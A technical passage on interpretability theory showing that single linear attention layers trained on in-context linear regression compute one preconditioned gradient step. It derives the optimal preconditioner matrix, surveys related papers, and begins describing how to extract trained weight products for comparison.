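# Preconditioned gradient descent in trained attention layers: the evidence from weight matrices

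## Linear attention and the gradient step it can compute

Small attention models that learn to solve linear regression from examples in their input often end up with weights that compute one step of gradient descent on those examples. A fixed matrix, the preconditioner, rescales the step separately in each direction, and the statistics of the training data determine its entries.

The claim matters for interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers usually guess at a model's algorithm by comparing its answers with those of known algorithms, but this cannot distinguish two algorithms that give nearly the same answers on the prompts tried. If the claim holds, the weights encode the algorithm, and researchers can check this by multiplying a few matrices and comparing the product with a formula.

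### In-context linear regression

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a language model does this when it reads "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →" and continues with "dog". Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, studied this using a problem with a known best answer. For every prompt they drew a new task vector $w^*$ from a standard normal distribution in $d = 20$ dimensions, drew inputs $x_i$ from the same distribution, and computed the labels $y_i = w^{*\top} x_i$ without noise. A transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with 12 layers and 9.5 million weights had to predict the label of a new input, the query.

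Least squares, the optimal method here, has zero error once it has 20 examples. The transformer's squared error, divided by $d$, was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40. It could not have reached these errors by memorizing training tasks, because even the best match among the 32 million task vectors in the training run would have left an error of about 0.2.

This behavioural evidence shows that the model does regression, but not how. One of the simple baselines in the same experiment averages $y_i x_i$ over the examples and takes the inner product of that average with the query, which is one gradient step, up to the step size. The 12-layer model beat this baseline by a wide margin, so a single step doesn't fully explain what a transformer of that size does. The strongest evidence from weights concerns much smaller models, many of them with one layer.

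Those smaller models read the prompt as a matrix with one column, or token, per example:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_n & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_n & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each token is an input stacked on its label. The query $x_q$ has a zero in place of its label, and the model writes its prediction there. Training minimises the in-context loss, which is the squared error on the query, averaged over prompts.

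Stacking $x$ on $y$ is a simplification, since text puts a question and its answer in different tokens. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) point out in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that with separate tokens, the analysis would also have to handle attention between labels, and between labels and inputs. A two-layer model can apparently do the stacking itself. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained one on separate tokens in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, and its loss matched one gradient step rather than two. Just before the loss fell, the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token, as if it were combining each input and its label in one token.

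### Attention without the softmax

An attention layer lets one token collect information from the others. Three weight matrices turn every token $z$ into a query vector $W_Q z$, a key vector $W_K z$ and a value vector $W_V z$. Each example's score is the inner product of its key vector with the query token's query vector. In standard attention, a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the query token.

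Linear attention leaves out the softmax and uses the raw scores. The query token becomes

$$z_q + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(W_{OV}\, z_i\right)\left(z_i^\top W_{KQ}\, z_q\right), \qquad W_{KQ} = W_K^\top W_Q, \quad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

The four matrices affect the layer's output only through two products. The key-query matrix (KQ) determines how strongly the query attends to each example, and the output-value matrix (OV) determines what an attended example contributes. A test should therefore compare predictions with these products, not with $W_K$ or $W_V$ alone. Even the products are not unique because, as von Oswald and colleagues note, multiplying OV by a number and dividing KQ by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

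Only part of each product reaches the prediction. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, show that it depends on the last row of OV and the first $d$ columns of KQ, so the remaining entries, starred here, can take any value:

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} * & * \\ v^\top & c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix} U & * \\ u^\top & * \end{pmatrix}$$

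Here $U$ is a $d \times d$ matrix, $u$ and $v$ are vectors and $c$ is a number. Write $b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$ for the average of label times input, $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ for the sample covariance of the prompt, and $m$ for the average of $y_i^2$. Multiplying out gives four terms:

$$\hat y = c\, b^\top U x_q \;+\; (v^\top b)(u^\top x_q) \;+\; v^\top S U x_q \;+\; c\,m\,(u^\top x_q)$$

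A symmetry argument removes most of this. Flip the sign of $w^*$ and every label flips, including the one the model must predict. The first two terms flip too, but the last two do not. Since $w^*$ and $-w^*$ are equally likely in training, the last two terms have no correlation with the right answer and only add error. The second term has the same form as the first, with the matrix $vu^\top$ in place of $cU$, so a different $U$ can absorb it. A model loses nothing by setting $u$ and $v$ to zero, and what remains is

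$$\hat y = c\, b^\top U x_q .$$

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, add that $u$ and $v$ stay at zero throughout training if they start there. They also warn that linear attention, despite its name, is a cubic function of the whole prompt, because each term of $b^\top U x_q$ multiplies a label, an example input and a query input. It is linear in the query input when the examples stay fixed.

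### Gradient descent and the preconditioner

Now forget the attention layer and fit a linear model to the $n$ examples by ordinary means. The loss is half the squared error $(y_i - w^\top x_i)^2$, averaged over the examples. Multiplying out the square gives the loss and its gradient in terms of $S$, $b$ and $m$:

$$L(w) = \tfrac12\, w^\top S\, w - b^\top w + \tfrac12\, m, \qquad \nabla L(w) = S w - b .$$

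Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from $w$. At $w = 0$ the gradient is $-b$, so one step gives the weights $\eta b$ and the prediction $\eta\, b^\top x_q$.

One gradient step works badly when inputs vary more in one direction than in another. Suppose the input covariance is $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, the task vector is $(1, 1)$, and the prompt is long enough for $S$ to equal $\Sigma$. The loss is then $\frac12\left[4(w_1 - 1)^2 + (w_2 - 1)^2\right]$. At the origin, the negative gradient points along $(4, 1)$, while the target lies along $(1, 1)$. A step size of 1/4 gets the first coordinate right but moves the second only a quarter of the way to its target. A step size of 1 gets the second coordinate right but moves the first to 4. The best step size, about 0.26, reduces the loss from 2.5 to 0.28.

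Preconditioned gradient descent replaces the single step size with a matrix $A$:

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - A\,\nabla L(w)$$

From $w = 0$ this gives $w = Ab$. In the example, $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/4, 1)$ shortens the step only along the steep axis, and the step lands on the target. If $A$ is a multiple of the identity, the method is plain gradient descent. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett make the same point more generally. For a long prompt, one plain step from zero predicts roughly $x_q^\top \Sigma w^*$, but the correct answer is $x_q^\top w^*$. No step size corrects this when the inputs are anisotropic, meaning that $\Sigma$ is not a multiple of the identity.

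The rescaling can also be pictured as a change to the inputs. If the first coordinate of every input is halved, both directions have variance 1, the ellipses become circles, and plain gradient descent heads straight for the target. Stanford University lecture slides on steepest descent show that, in general, a step rescaled by a symmetric positive definite matrix is an ordinary gradient step after a change of variables, and that the choice of matrix strongly affects the speed.

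*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, notes that a rule adapted to one covariance may do harm under another. If the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1/4, 1)$ is applied to prompts whose covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, with the same task vector, the step ends at $(0.25, 4)$ and the loss rises from 2.5, the loss from always predicting zero, to about 18.

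### The weight construction

The prediction of the attention layer was $c\, b^\top U x_q$, and one gradient step predicts $\eta\, b^\top x_q$. The two agree when $U$ is the identity and $c = \eta$. That is the core of Proposition 1 of von Oswald and colleagues, who give the weights in block form. With a single label per example and $W_0$ for the starting weights of the linear model (a row vector), they set

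$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \frac{\eta}{n}\, I .$$

Their factor $1/n$ sits inside $W_O$, so the sum over examples needs no further averaging. Set $W_0 = 0$ and follow one example through the layer. Its key is $(x_i, 0)$ and the query vector is $(x_q, 0)$, which makes the score $x_i^\top x_q$. Its value is $(0, -y_i)$. The inputs in the query token do not change, and its label slot goes from 0 to

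$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, x_i^\top x_q = -\eta\, b^\top x_q ,$$

which is the gradient-descent prediction with the wrong sign. A final multiplication by $-1$ corrects it.

Because of the minus sign, when the same layer updates the example tokens, each label $y_j$ becomes $y_j - \eta\, b^\top x_j$, the part of the label that the new weights do not yet explain. Another layer of the same kind then works on these residuals, and its update is the next gradient step. The model changes the data instead of storing $w$, and the effect on the loss is identical.

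To get a preconditioned step, put a matrix $A$ where KQ had the identity block. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove the general version for any number of layers, each with its own $A$. For one layer the algebra is short. The score becomes $x_i^\top A x_q$, the step size disappears into $A$, and the prediction is

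$$\hat y = b^\top A x_q = (Ab)^\top x_q$$

for symmetric $A$, where $Ab$ is the preconditioned step from zero.

Papers differ in where they put the sign and the $1/n$. Ahn and colleagues put a 1 in the corner of OV and $-A$ in KQ, then flip the sign of the output. Mahankali and colleagues use a positive $\eta$ in OV, leave the output's sign unchanged, and sum over the examples without dividing by $n$. A trained KQ block that looks like minus the expected matrix therefore can't be counted as evidence against the gradient step without also checking the sign of OV.

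Once $u$ and $v$ are zero, a one-layer model computes $b^\top M x_q$ for some matrix $M$, however it was trained, and one can always call $M$ a preconditioner. Saying that the layer implements preconditioned gradient descent is therefore not very informative by itself. Even a matrix with a negative eigenvalue would fit the description, though its step can increase the loss on the in-context examples. Mahankali and colleagues found a related effect. They proved that one gradient step on a linear regression problem minimizes the training loss even when the labels come from a nonlinear function such as a random neural network, and they think the likely reason is that the architecture can't compute anything more complex. The description is informative only if the matrix is specified in advance and the trained weights match it.

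### One prompt worked by hand

Take $d = 2$, the task vector $w^* = (1, 2)$, and three examples with inputs $(3, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-3, 1)$. Their labels are 5, 2 and $-1$. The query is $(1, 1)$, so the right answer is 3. The step size is $\eta = 1/4$, and the preconditioner is again $A = \mathrm{diag}(1/4, 1)$.

To write the calculation as gradient descent, we start by averaging each label times its input. The three products are $(15, 5)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(3, -1)$, and their average is $b = (6, 2)$. One plain step from zero gives the weights $\frac14(6, 2) = (1.5, 0.5)$ and the prediction $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$. The preconditioned step gives the weights $Ab = (1.5, 2)$ and the prediction $1.5 + 2 = 3.5$.

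As attention, the calculation never forms any weights. The layer scores each example against the query, multiplies the score by the label, and averages:

| Input | Label | Score with identity block | Label × score | Score with $A$ | Label × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | 4 | 20 | 1.75 | 8.75 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (−3, 1) | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average | | | 8 | | 3.5 |

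With the identity block the average is 8, and multiplying by $\eta = 1/4$ gives 2. With $A$ in the block the average is 3.5 at once. Both match the gradient calculation. (The third example has a score of $-2$ under the identity block. A softmax could never give it a negative weight, which is one reason why softmax attention needs separate treatment.)

On the three examples, the squared-error loss is 5 at $w = 0$, 1.875 after the plain step and 0.75 after the preconditioned one. The preconditioned step leaves some loss because the sample covariance of this prompt is $\mathrm{diag}(6, 1)$, not $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$. Dividing by 6 along the first axis would have recovered $w^*$ exactly, as least squares does, but the divisor would then have to change from prompt to prompt, and a trained weight matrix is the same for all of them. Mahankali and colleagues describe this as a limit on the functions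 the layer can represent, since its effective weights are at most quadratic in the example inputs, while least squares and its regularised relatives need the inverse of a matrix built from those inputs.

### Expressible, optimal, reached

The construction proves that some setting of the weights computes the gradient step, but not that a trained model has those weights. Researchers easily conflate the two claims. There are three separate questions: what the weights can express, which weights minimise the loss, and which weights training reaches.

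Proposition 1 shows only what a linear attention layer can express, and such results are easy to obtain. Working in parallel, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proposed a different construction that uses a chain of transformer layers for a single step of gradient descent with weight decay. Von Oswald and colleagues objected that nobody knew whether optimisation finds such weights. The same objection applies to their own construction until someone examines trained models. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the same one-step result and states that it should not count as an explanation of in-context learning as people observe it, because practical transformers break its assumptions.

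In 2023, Ahn and colleagues and Mahankali and colleagues independently proved that the in-context loss of a single linear attention layer has a global minimum at one gradient step when the inputs are isotropic, and at one preconditioned step when they are not. The best preconditioning matrix is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$ for long prompts, but shorter prompts need a correction. The claim is testable because the matrix can be calculated before any model is trained.

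Training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum, because the loss is not convex in the weights and has critical points, where its gradient is zero, that are not minima. The simplest example is the point where all weights are zero. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer on fresh prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions and found that, after they corrected one scale factor, its weight products visually matched those of the construction. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett then proved that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to the optimum. Their proof assumes that only the label entry of OV and the input block of KQ are nonzero at the start, that this block is positive semidefinite, and that the scale is small enough. They left open whether gradient flow converges from other random starts.

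Later work makes this last question look less simple. Theorists usually train the key-query product as one merged matrix, whereas real transformers train two separate factors. Zhang, Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2025. With enough heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), both versions can express the same functions, and both eventually approach the same solution. But the merged version has only two sets of critical points, at zero and at the optimum, while the separate version with rank-one factors has $2^d$ different functions at which training can stall. From a small initialisation, training moves from one of these functions to the next and learns the directions of the input covariance one by one. Someone who extracts the matrix during a plateau will find a few directions rescaled correctly and the rest at zero, and could easily mistake that for a refutation.

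The merged form is still common. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) again starts from a layer without softmax, with key and query merged and the value matrix set to the identity. That choice fixes the relevant row of OV in advance and leaves KQ as the only matrix to learn. It is a reasonable way to get an exact theory, but training such a model cannot show whether OV would reach that form if it were also learned.

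## Deriving the matrix that training should find

If the vectors $u$ and $v$, which link input entries to label entries, are zero, and we rescale OV and KQ so that the label entry $c$ equals 1, a single linear attention layer outputs

$$\hat y = b^\top U x_q .$$

Any matrix $U$ counts as a preconditioner here, with $A = U^\top$, even one filled with random numbers.

So the claim requires only that $u$ and $v$ be zero in a trained layer and that $U$ be one particular matrix. The statistics of the training prompts determine both conditions.

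### Why the linking blocks vanish

The sign-flip argument showed that a layer loses nothing by setting $u$ and $v$ to zero. With slightly more work, the same argument shows that an optimal layer must do so. With $c = 1$, the output has a part that changes sign with $w^*$ and a part that does not:

$$b^\top\!\left(U + v u^\top\right) x_q \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^\top S U x_q + m\, u^\top x_q .$$

The part on the right has no correlation with the correct answer or with the part on the left, so its mean square adds to the loss. At a minimum of the loss, it must therefore be zero on essentially every prompt. But $m$, the average squared label, changes with the task vector while $S$ does not, so the two terms cannot cancel each other, and $u$ has to be zero. The remaining term, $v^\top S U x_q$, vanishes only if $v$ is also zero, because the best $U$ is invertible. A layer with $c = 0$ cannot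 reach the optimum in two or more dimensions, because its only useful term, $(v^\top b)(u^\top x_q)$, amounts to a matrix of rank one, and the optimum has full rank.

Ahn and colleagues derived the matrix differently. They gave each coordinate of the query its own unrestricted matrix. This turns a non-convex problem into several convex ones, which they then solved. The solutions all share one row of OV, so a real layer can attain them all at once.

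Both arguments need the training distribution to be symmetric. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, give a general condition, which is that every odd-order moment of the inputs and the task vector must be zero, and likewise for the label noise. The inputs and task vector may depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2025 study of training dynamics, broke this condition by giving between 20% and 100% of the training prompts the same fixed task vector, so that memorising it reduced the loss. The average task vector was then no longer zero, the gradients on $u$ and $v$ no longer vanished, and the extra terms could no longer be ignored. Someone who finds nonzero linking blocks in a trained layer should therefore first check the average of the training task vectors, because a small fixed pool rarely averages to exactly zero.

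### The optimum as a least-squares fit

Written out, the output is $\sum_{j,k} U_{jk}\, b_j x_{q,k}$. It is linear in the entries of $U$, so finding the best $U$ is an ordinary linear regression whose $d^2$ regressors are the entries of the matrix $b x_q^\top$. Each training prompt supplies one data point, with the query's label as the target. Zhang and colleagues call $b x_q^\top$ a cubic feature.

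At the best fit, the error has no correlation with any regressor:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\, b \left(y_q - b^\top U x_q\right) x_q^\top \right] = 0 .$$

Suppose that $w^*$ is standard normal and the labels have no noise. Then $b = S w^*$ and $y_q = w^{*\top} x_q$. The query is independent of the examples, so each expectation splits into factors:

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[b\, w^{*\top}\right] \Sigma \;=\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[b\, b^\top\right] U\, \Sigma .$$

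Averaging over $w^*$ turns $w^* w^{*\top}$ into the identity. The factor $\mathbb{E}[b w^{*\top}]$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[S] = \Sigma$, and $\mathbb{E}[b b^\top]$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[S^2]$. Cancelling $\Sigma$ on the right leaves

$$U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[S^2\right]^{-1} \Sigma .$$

The remaining job is to average $S^2$. Since $S$ is an average of $n$ matrices $x_i x_i^\top$, its square contains $n^2$ products. In $n(n-1)$ of them the two examples differ, and the product averages to $\Sigma^2$. In the other $n$ an example meets itself, and for normally distributed inputs the average is $2\Sigma^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\Sigma$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the input. Dividing by $n^2$ gives

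$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[S^2\right] = \Sigma^2 + \frac{\Sigma^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\,\Sigma}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = \left(\Sigma + \frac{\Sigma + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\, I}{n}\right)^{-1}.$$

This is Theorem 1 of Ahn and colleagues in different notation. They work along the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. If $\lambda_i$ is an eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, the matching eigenvalue of $U$ is

$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

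which is the expression in their theorem, apart from the minus sign that they put in KQ. Their theorem identifies one global minimum, up to rescaling OV against KQ. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, treat $U$ itself as the trained parameter and show that the minimum is unique when $\Sigma$ is positive definite. A tester has one target matrix, then, not a family of them. (If the inputs never vary in some direction, the data say nothing about that part of $U$.)

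For isotropic inputs with $\Sigma = I$ the formula reduces to $n/(n+d+1)$ times the identity. With $d = 5$ and $n = 20$ that is $20/26$, or 0.77. For $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ and $n = 20$ the trace is 1.25, and the two entries are

$$\frac{1}{1.05 \times 1 + 0.0625} = 0.90 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1.05 \times 0.25 + 0.0625} = 3.08 .$$

The pure inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ would be $\mathrm{diag}(1, 4)$, but a trained layer with 3.08 as the second diagonal entry is still consistent with the theory.

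These numbers change when training prompts vary in length. Many models train on such prompts, for instance because the loss covers every position in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a layer that divides by the number of examples, $1/n$ in the formula then becomes the average of $1/n$ over the prompts, which short prompts dominate. With lengths spread evenly from 1 to 20, the average is 0.18, compared with 0.05 when every prompt has 20 examples, and the isotropic prediction for $d = 5$ falls from 0.77 to 0.48.

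The prediction also depends on the shape of the input distribution, because the products that pair an example with itself involve fourth moments. If every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the covariance is still the identity, but those products average to $dI$ instead of $(d+2)I$. The prediction becomes $n/(n+d-1)$, or 0.83.

### Where the finite-prompt correction comes from

The correction is easiest to see with a diagonal $\Sigma$, where the layer estimates each coordinate $w^*_j$ by multiplying $b_j$ by $U_{jj}$. The best multiplier for guessing one zero-mean quantity from another is their covariance divided by the variance of the one in hand. Here that is $\lambda_j / \mathbb{E}[b_j^2]$. On a very long prompt $b_j$ equals $\lambda_j w^*_j$, and the multiplier is $1/\lambda_j$. On a shorter one,

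$$b_j = S_{jj}\, w^*_j + \sum_{k \neq j} S_{jk}\, w^*_k .$$

The sample variance $S_{jj}$ fluctuates around $\lambda_j$, which adds $2\lambda_j^2/n$ to the mean square of $b_j$. In a short prompt, the input coordinates also correlate by chance, so the other entries of the task vector contribute to $b_j$ and add $\lambda_j\left(\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) - \lambda_j\right)/n$. None of this extra variation helps predict $w^*_j$, so the best multiplier shrinks.

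Ahn and colleagues say that the trace term acts as a regulariser, and it closely resembles the penalty in ridge regression. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, which adds a multiple of the identity to the sample covariance before inverting. Similarly, the formula for $U$ adds $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$ times the identity to $\Sigma$. This shrinks the inverse much more in directions where the inputs vary little than in directions where they vary a lot. In the example, it is the main reason the second entry falls 23% below the pure inverse while the first falls only 10%.

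Omitting the correction increases the loss, especially with few examples. With isotropic inputs, $d = 5$ and $n = 20$, always predicting zero gives a loss of 5, the pure inverse gives 1.5, and the corrected matrix gives 1.15. With only five examples, the pure inverse gives 6, which is worse than predicting zero, and the corrected matrix gives 2.73.

Very different matrices can also have similar losses. Wu and colleagues calculate exactly how much a wrong matrix increases the loss. For diagonal matrices, an error $\delta_j$ in entry $j$ adds $\lambda_j\, \mathbb{E}[b_j^2]\, \delta_j^2$ to the loss. For $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ and $n = 20$, an error in the second entry adds about 55 times less than an error of the same size in the first. A layer whose second entry is 10% too low has a loss only about 1% above the minimum. Loss curves are therefore a poor substitute for reading the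 weights, particularly in low-variance directions, where the corrected and uncorrected predictions differ most.

### Other task vectors, noise and labels

So far $w^*$ has been standard normal and the labels exact. Li and colleagues solved the general case for normally distributed data. Let $\Omega$ be the covariance of $w^*$, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the label noise, and let $\tau = \mathrm{tr}(\Omega\Sigma) + \sigma^2$ be the total variance of a label. In the notation used here, their Theorem 1 becomes

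$$U = \left(\Sigma + \frac{\Sigma + \tau\, \Omega^{-1}}{n}\right)^{-1}.$$

The same normal equations produce this matrix, with $\Omega$ replacing the identity throughout and a noise term $\sigma^2 \Sigma / n$ added to $\mathbb{E}[b b^\top]$. The table gives some cases with $n = 20$.

| Input covariance | Covariance of $w^*$ | Noise variance | Diagonal of $U$ | Second entry ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
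| diag(1, 0.25) | identity | 0 | 0.90, 3.08 | 3.42 |
| diag(1, 0.25) | identity | 1 | 0.86, 2.67 | 3.10 |
| diag(1, 0.25) | diag(1, 4) | 0 | 0.87, 3.48 | 4.00 |
| identity | diag(1, 0.25) | 0 | 0.90, 0.77 | 0.86 |

The third row is an instance of a 2023 theorem by Mahankali and colleagues, who let $w^*$ have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. The optimum is then exactly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}$ at every prompt length, and only its scale depends on $n$. They prove this by substituting $x = \Sigma^{1/2} z$, which makes both the inputs and the task vector isotropic. Converting the solution back to the original variables gives the factor $\Sigma^{-1}$.

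Ahn and colleagues use a standard normal $w^*$ for their one-layer theorem and a $w^*$ with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ for deeper models, so the two target matrices are easy to confuse. A tester who compares $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a layer trained on standard normal task vectors will find a ratio of 3.42 instead of the expected 4, and might attribute the difference to incomplete training.

As the last row shows, isotropic inputs give plain gradient descent only if the task vector is isotropic too, a condition the usual summary leaves out. Otherwise, the layer should take larger steps in the directions where $w^*$ tends to be large, but this effect disappears as prompts get longer.

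For the fully isotropic case, Mahankali and colleagues prove that every global minimum computes $\eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_q$, with a single value of $\eta$. This is stronger than proving that one good setting exists. The result follows mostly from rotational symmetry. Rotating all the data leaves the training distribution unchanged, so the best matrix must also be unchanged by every rotation, and only multiples of the identity are. They write $\eta$ as a ratio of two expectations, which evaluates to $1/(n + d + 1 + \sigma^2)$, so noise makes the step smaller. With $d = 5$ and $n = 20$, raising the noise variance from 0 to 5 lowers the multiple of the identity from 0.77 to 0.65 (after multiplying $\eta$ by $n$, since they sum over the examples instead of averaging).

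The same symmetry explains the result of Mahankali and colleagues for nonlinear labels. Their result holds for any random family of functions whose distribution is unchanged by rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of the output, provided the inputs are isotropic. Only the step size depends on the family. For labels equal to $(w^{*\top} x)^3$, where $w^*$ is a random vector of length 1, the normal equations with $d = 5$ and $n = 20$ give 0.54 times the identity, compared with 0.77 for linear labels. A trained $U$ proportional to the identity therefore isn't evidence that the model learned from linear data, and an unexpectedly small multiple may be due more to the labels than to training.

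Li and colleagues also drop the assumption that the examples are independent of the query. In a simplified model of retrieval, where someone picks examples that resemble the query, each example has correlation $\alpha$ with it. When $d$ is large and $\alpha$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, the optimum remains close to a multiple of the identity, but the multiple changes to about

$$\frac{n}{\kappa n + d + \sigma^2}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha^2 d + 1 .$$

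The loss falls as if the prompt held $\kappa$ times as many examples. For $d = n = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, $\kappa$ is 1.8, and the predicted multiple is about 0.36 instead of 0.49.

The optimal matrix changes again when the key and query matrices are too narrow for $U$ to have full rank, as is common in attention heads. Li and colleagues show that the best symmetric matrix of rank $r$ is still a preconditioner, but it keeps only the $r$ directions that contribute most to the variance of the labels. For $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ with a standard normal $w^*$ and rank one, its diagonal entries are 0.90 and 0. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) derives a similar truncation in a simpler model, in which the prompt supplies the task vector plus noise. The optimal layer keeps the leading eigenvectors of the task vector's covariance and shrinks each by an amount that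 depends on the noise.

Li and colleagues checked their formulas by training layers with $d = 20$ on clean labels, noisy labels and correlated task vectors. They trained each model from at least 20 different initial weights and kept the lowest test loss, which lay on the predicted curves. This is good evidence about where the minimum is, but not about what a typical training run reaches, and they compared only losses, not matrices. They also proved that H3, a layer built from convolutions and gating instead of attention, has the same minimum loss under mild conditions.

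### One step, least squares or Newton's method

The literature has several names for the computation performed by the matrix just derived. Ahn, Mahankali and their colleagues call it one step of gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues say that the trained layer approximately implements least squares. Wu and colleagues call it a regularised Newton step. All three describe the same prediction, but the names suggest different behaviour on prompts of ordinary length.

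It helps to set the weights that each method would use side by side:

$$\text{least squares:}\quad S^{-1} b$$

$$\text{ridge regression:}\quad \left(S + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\Omega^{-1}\right)^{-1} b$$

$$\text{trained layer:}\quad \left(\Sigma + \frac{\Sigma + \tau\,\Omega^{-1}}{n}\right)^{-1} b$$

Ridge regression with this penalty is the best possible method when the task vectors and noise are normally distributed. The trained layer differs from it mainly in using $\Sigma$, an average over the training distribution, instead of $S$, the covariance of the current prompt. It also uses $\tau$, the total variance of a label, where ridge regression uses only the noise variance. Because the layer cannot correct for chance fluctuations in $S$, the signal in the labels acts like extra noise. As $n$ grows, $S$ approaches $\Sigma$, the penalties vanish, and all three expressions converge to $w^*$.

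Newton's method preconditions the gradient with the inverse of the loss's second-derivative matrix, and here that matrix is $S$. Starting from zero, one Newton step reaches the least-squares solution. The layer takes this step with a regularised $\Sigma$ in place of $S$. "Newton step" is a fair description of why the preconditioner resembles an inverse covariance, but it can mislead readers into thinking that the layer computes the inverse for each prompt.

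Training fits $U$ by least squares across prompts, with $b x_q^\top$ as the regressors, and the trained layer approximates a least-squares fit within each prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe this relation as a duality. For the isotropic case, Mahankali and colleagues explain why the fit within a prompt is only approximate. They show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective weights and the ridge solution. Ridge regression is therefore the target, and one gradient step is the closest that a single layer can get to it.

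Some later papers lose the distinction. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) states as a lemma that optimally trained linear attention performs exactly ridge regression on the examples, and credits Ahn and colleagues with the key insight. This is wrong for a single layer, which cannot invert a matrix that depends on the prompt. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) uses "one step" in another sense. It sets the weights of a softmax head by hand and shows that, on very long prompts, the output points in the direction of a plain gradient step on the loss over the whole data distribution. The preconditioner for that step is the identity, whereas a trained linear layer's would be approximately $\Sigma^{-1}$.

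For one linear layer, the algebra settles which name describes the mechanism. The question is empirical for models whose weights are harder to read. A good test for them uses prompts on which the methods give different predictions, such as noiseless prompts with more examples than dimensions. With isotropic inputs and $d = 5$, least squares has zero error from the fifth example onwards. A layer with the optimal one-step matrix for each prompt length still has a loss of 1.15 at 20 examples, 0.28 at 100 and 0.03 at 1,000.

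Noise can eliminate the gap between the one-step layer and least squares. With $d = 5$, $n = 20$ and a noise variance of 5, the expected squared error in predicting the noise-free label is 1.77 for the one-step layer and 1.79 for least squares. Wu and colleagues report that a trained layer's error matches that of optimally tuned ridge regression when test prompts are about as long as training prompts. This result concerns errors, and it cannot extend to the noiseless case above, where ridge regression reduces to least squares and has no error.

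Rescaling the examples is a sharper test. If every example input doubles while $w^*$ and the query stay the same, the labels double too. Least squares still gives the same prediction, because the same task vector fits. But the average $b$ becomes four times as large, so a layer that multiplies it by a fixed matrix gives a prediction four times as large.

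## Extracting the trained matrices and comparing them with the prediction

The formula for the optimum gives one target matrix for each training distribution. To compare a trained layer with this target, a researcher computes the KQ and OV products and drops the entries that cannot affect the output. The researcher then checks that $u$ and $v$ are near zero, removes the scale and sign that can be shifted from one product to the other, and compares the remaining $d \times d$ block with the target.

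A made-up layer will serve as an example. Its training prompts had 20 noiseless examples, input covariance $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.25)$ and standard normal task vectors, so the predicted matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(0.90, 3.08)$. After training, its products are

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & -0.01 & 0.03 \\ 0.01 & 0.02 & -0.02 \\ 0.00 & 0.01 & -2.00 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{KQ} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.45 & 0.00 & 0.31 \\ 0.01 & -1.52 & -0.12 \\ 0.00 & 0.01 & 0.27 \end{pmatrix}.$$

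At first sight neither resembles the prediction.

### From the weights to one matrix

The comparison uses products because the separate factors are arbitrary. If $W_Q$ is multiplied by any invertible matrix $G$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $G$, the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ stays the same. A trained $W_Q$ can therefore look like noise even when this product is almost perfectly diagonal. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) concludes more generally that a measurement on one factor describes the chosen representation and not the attention head.

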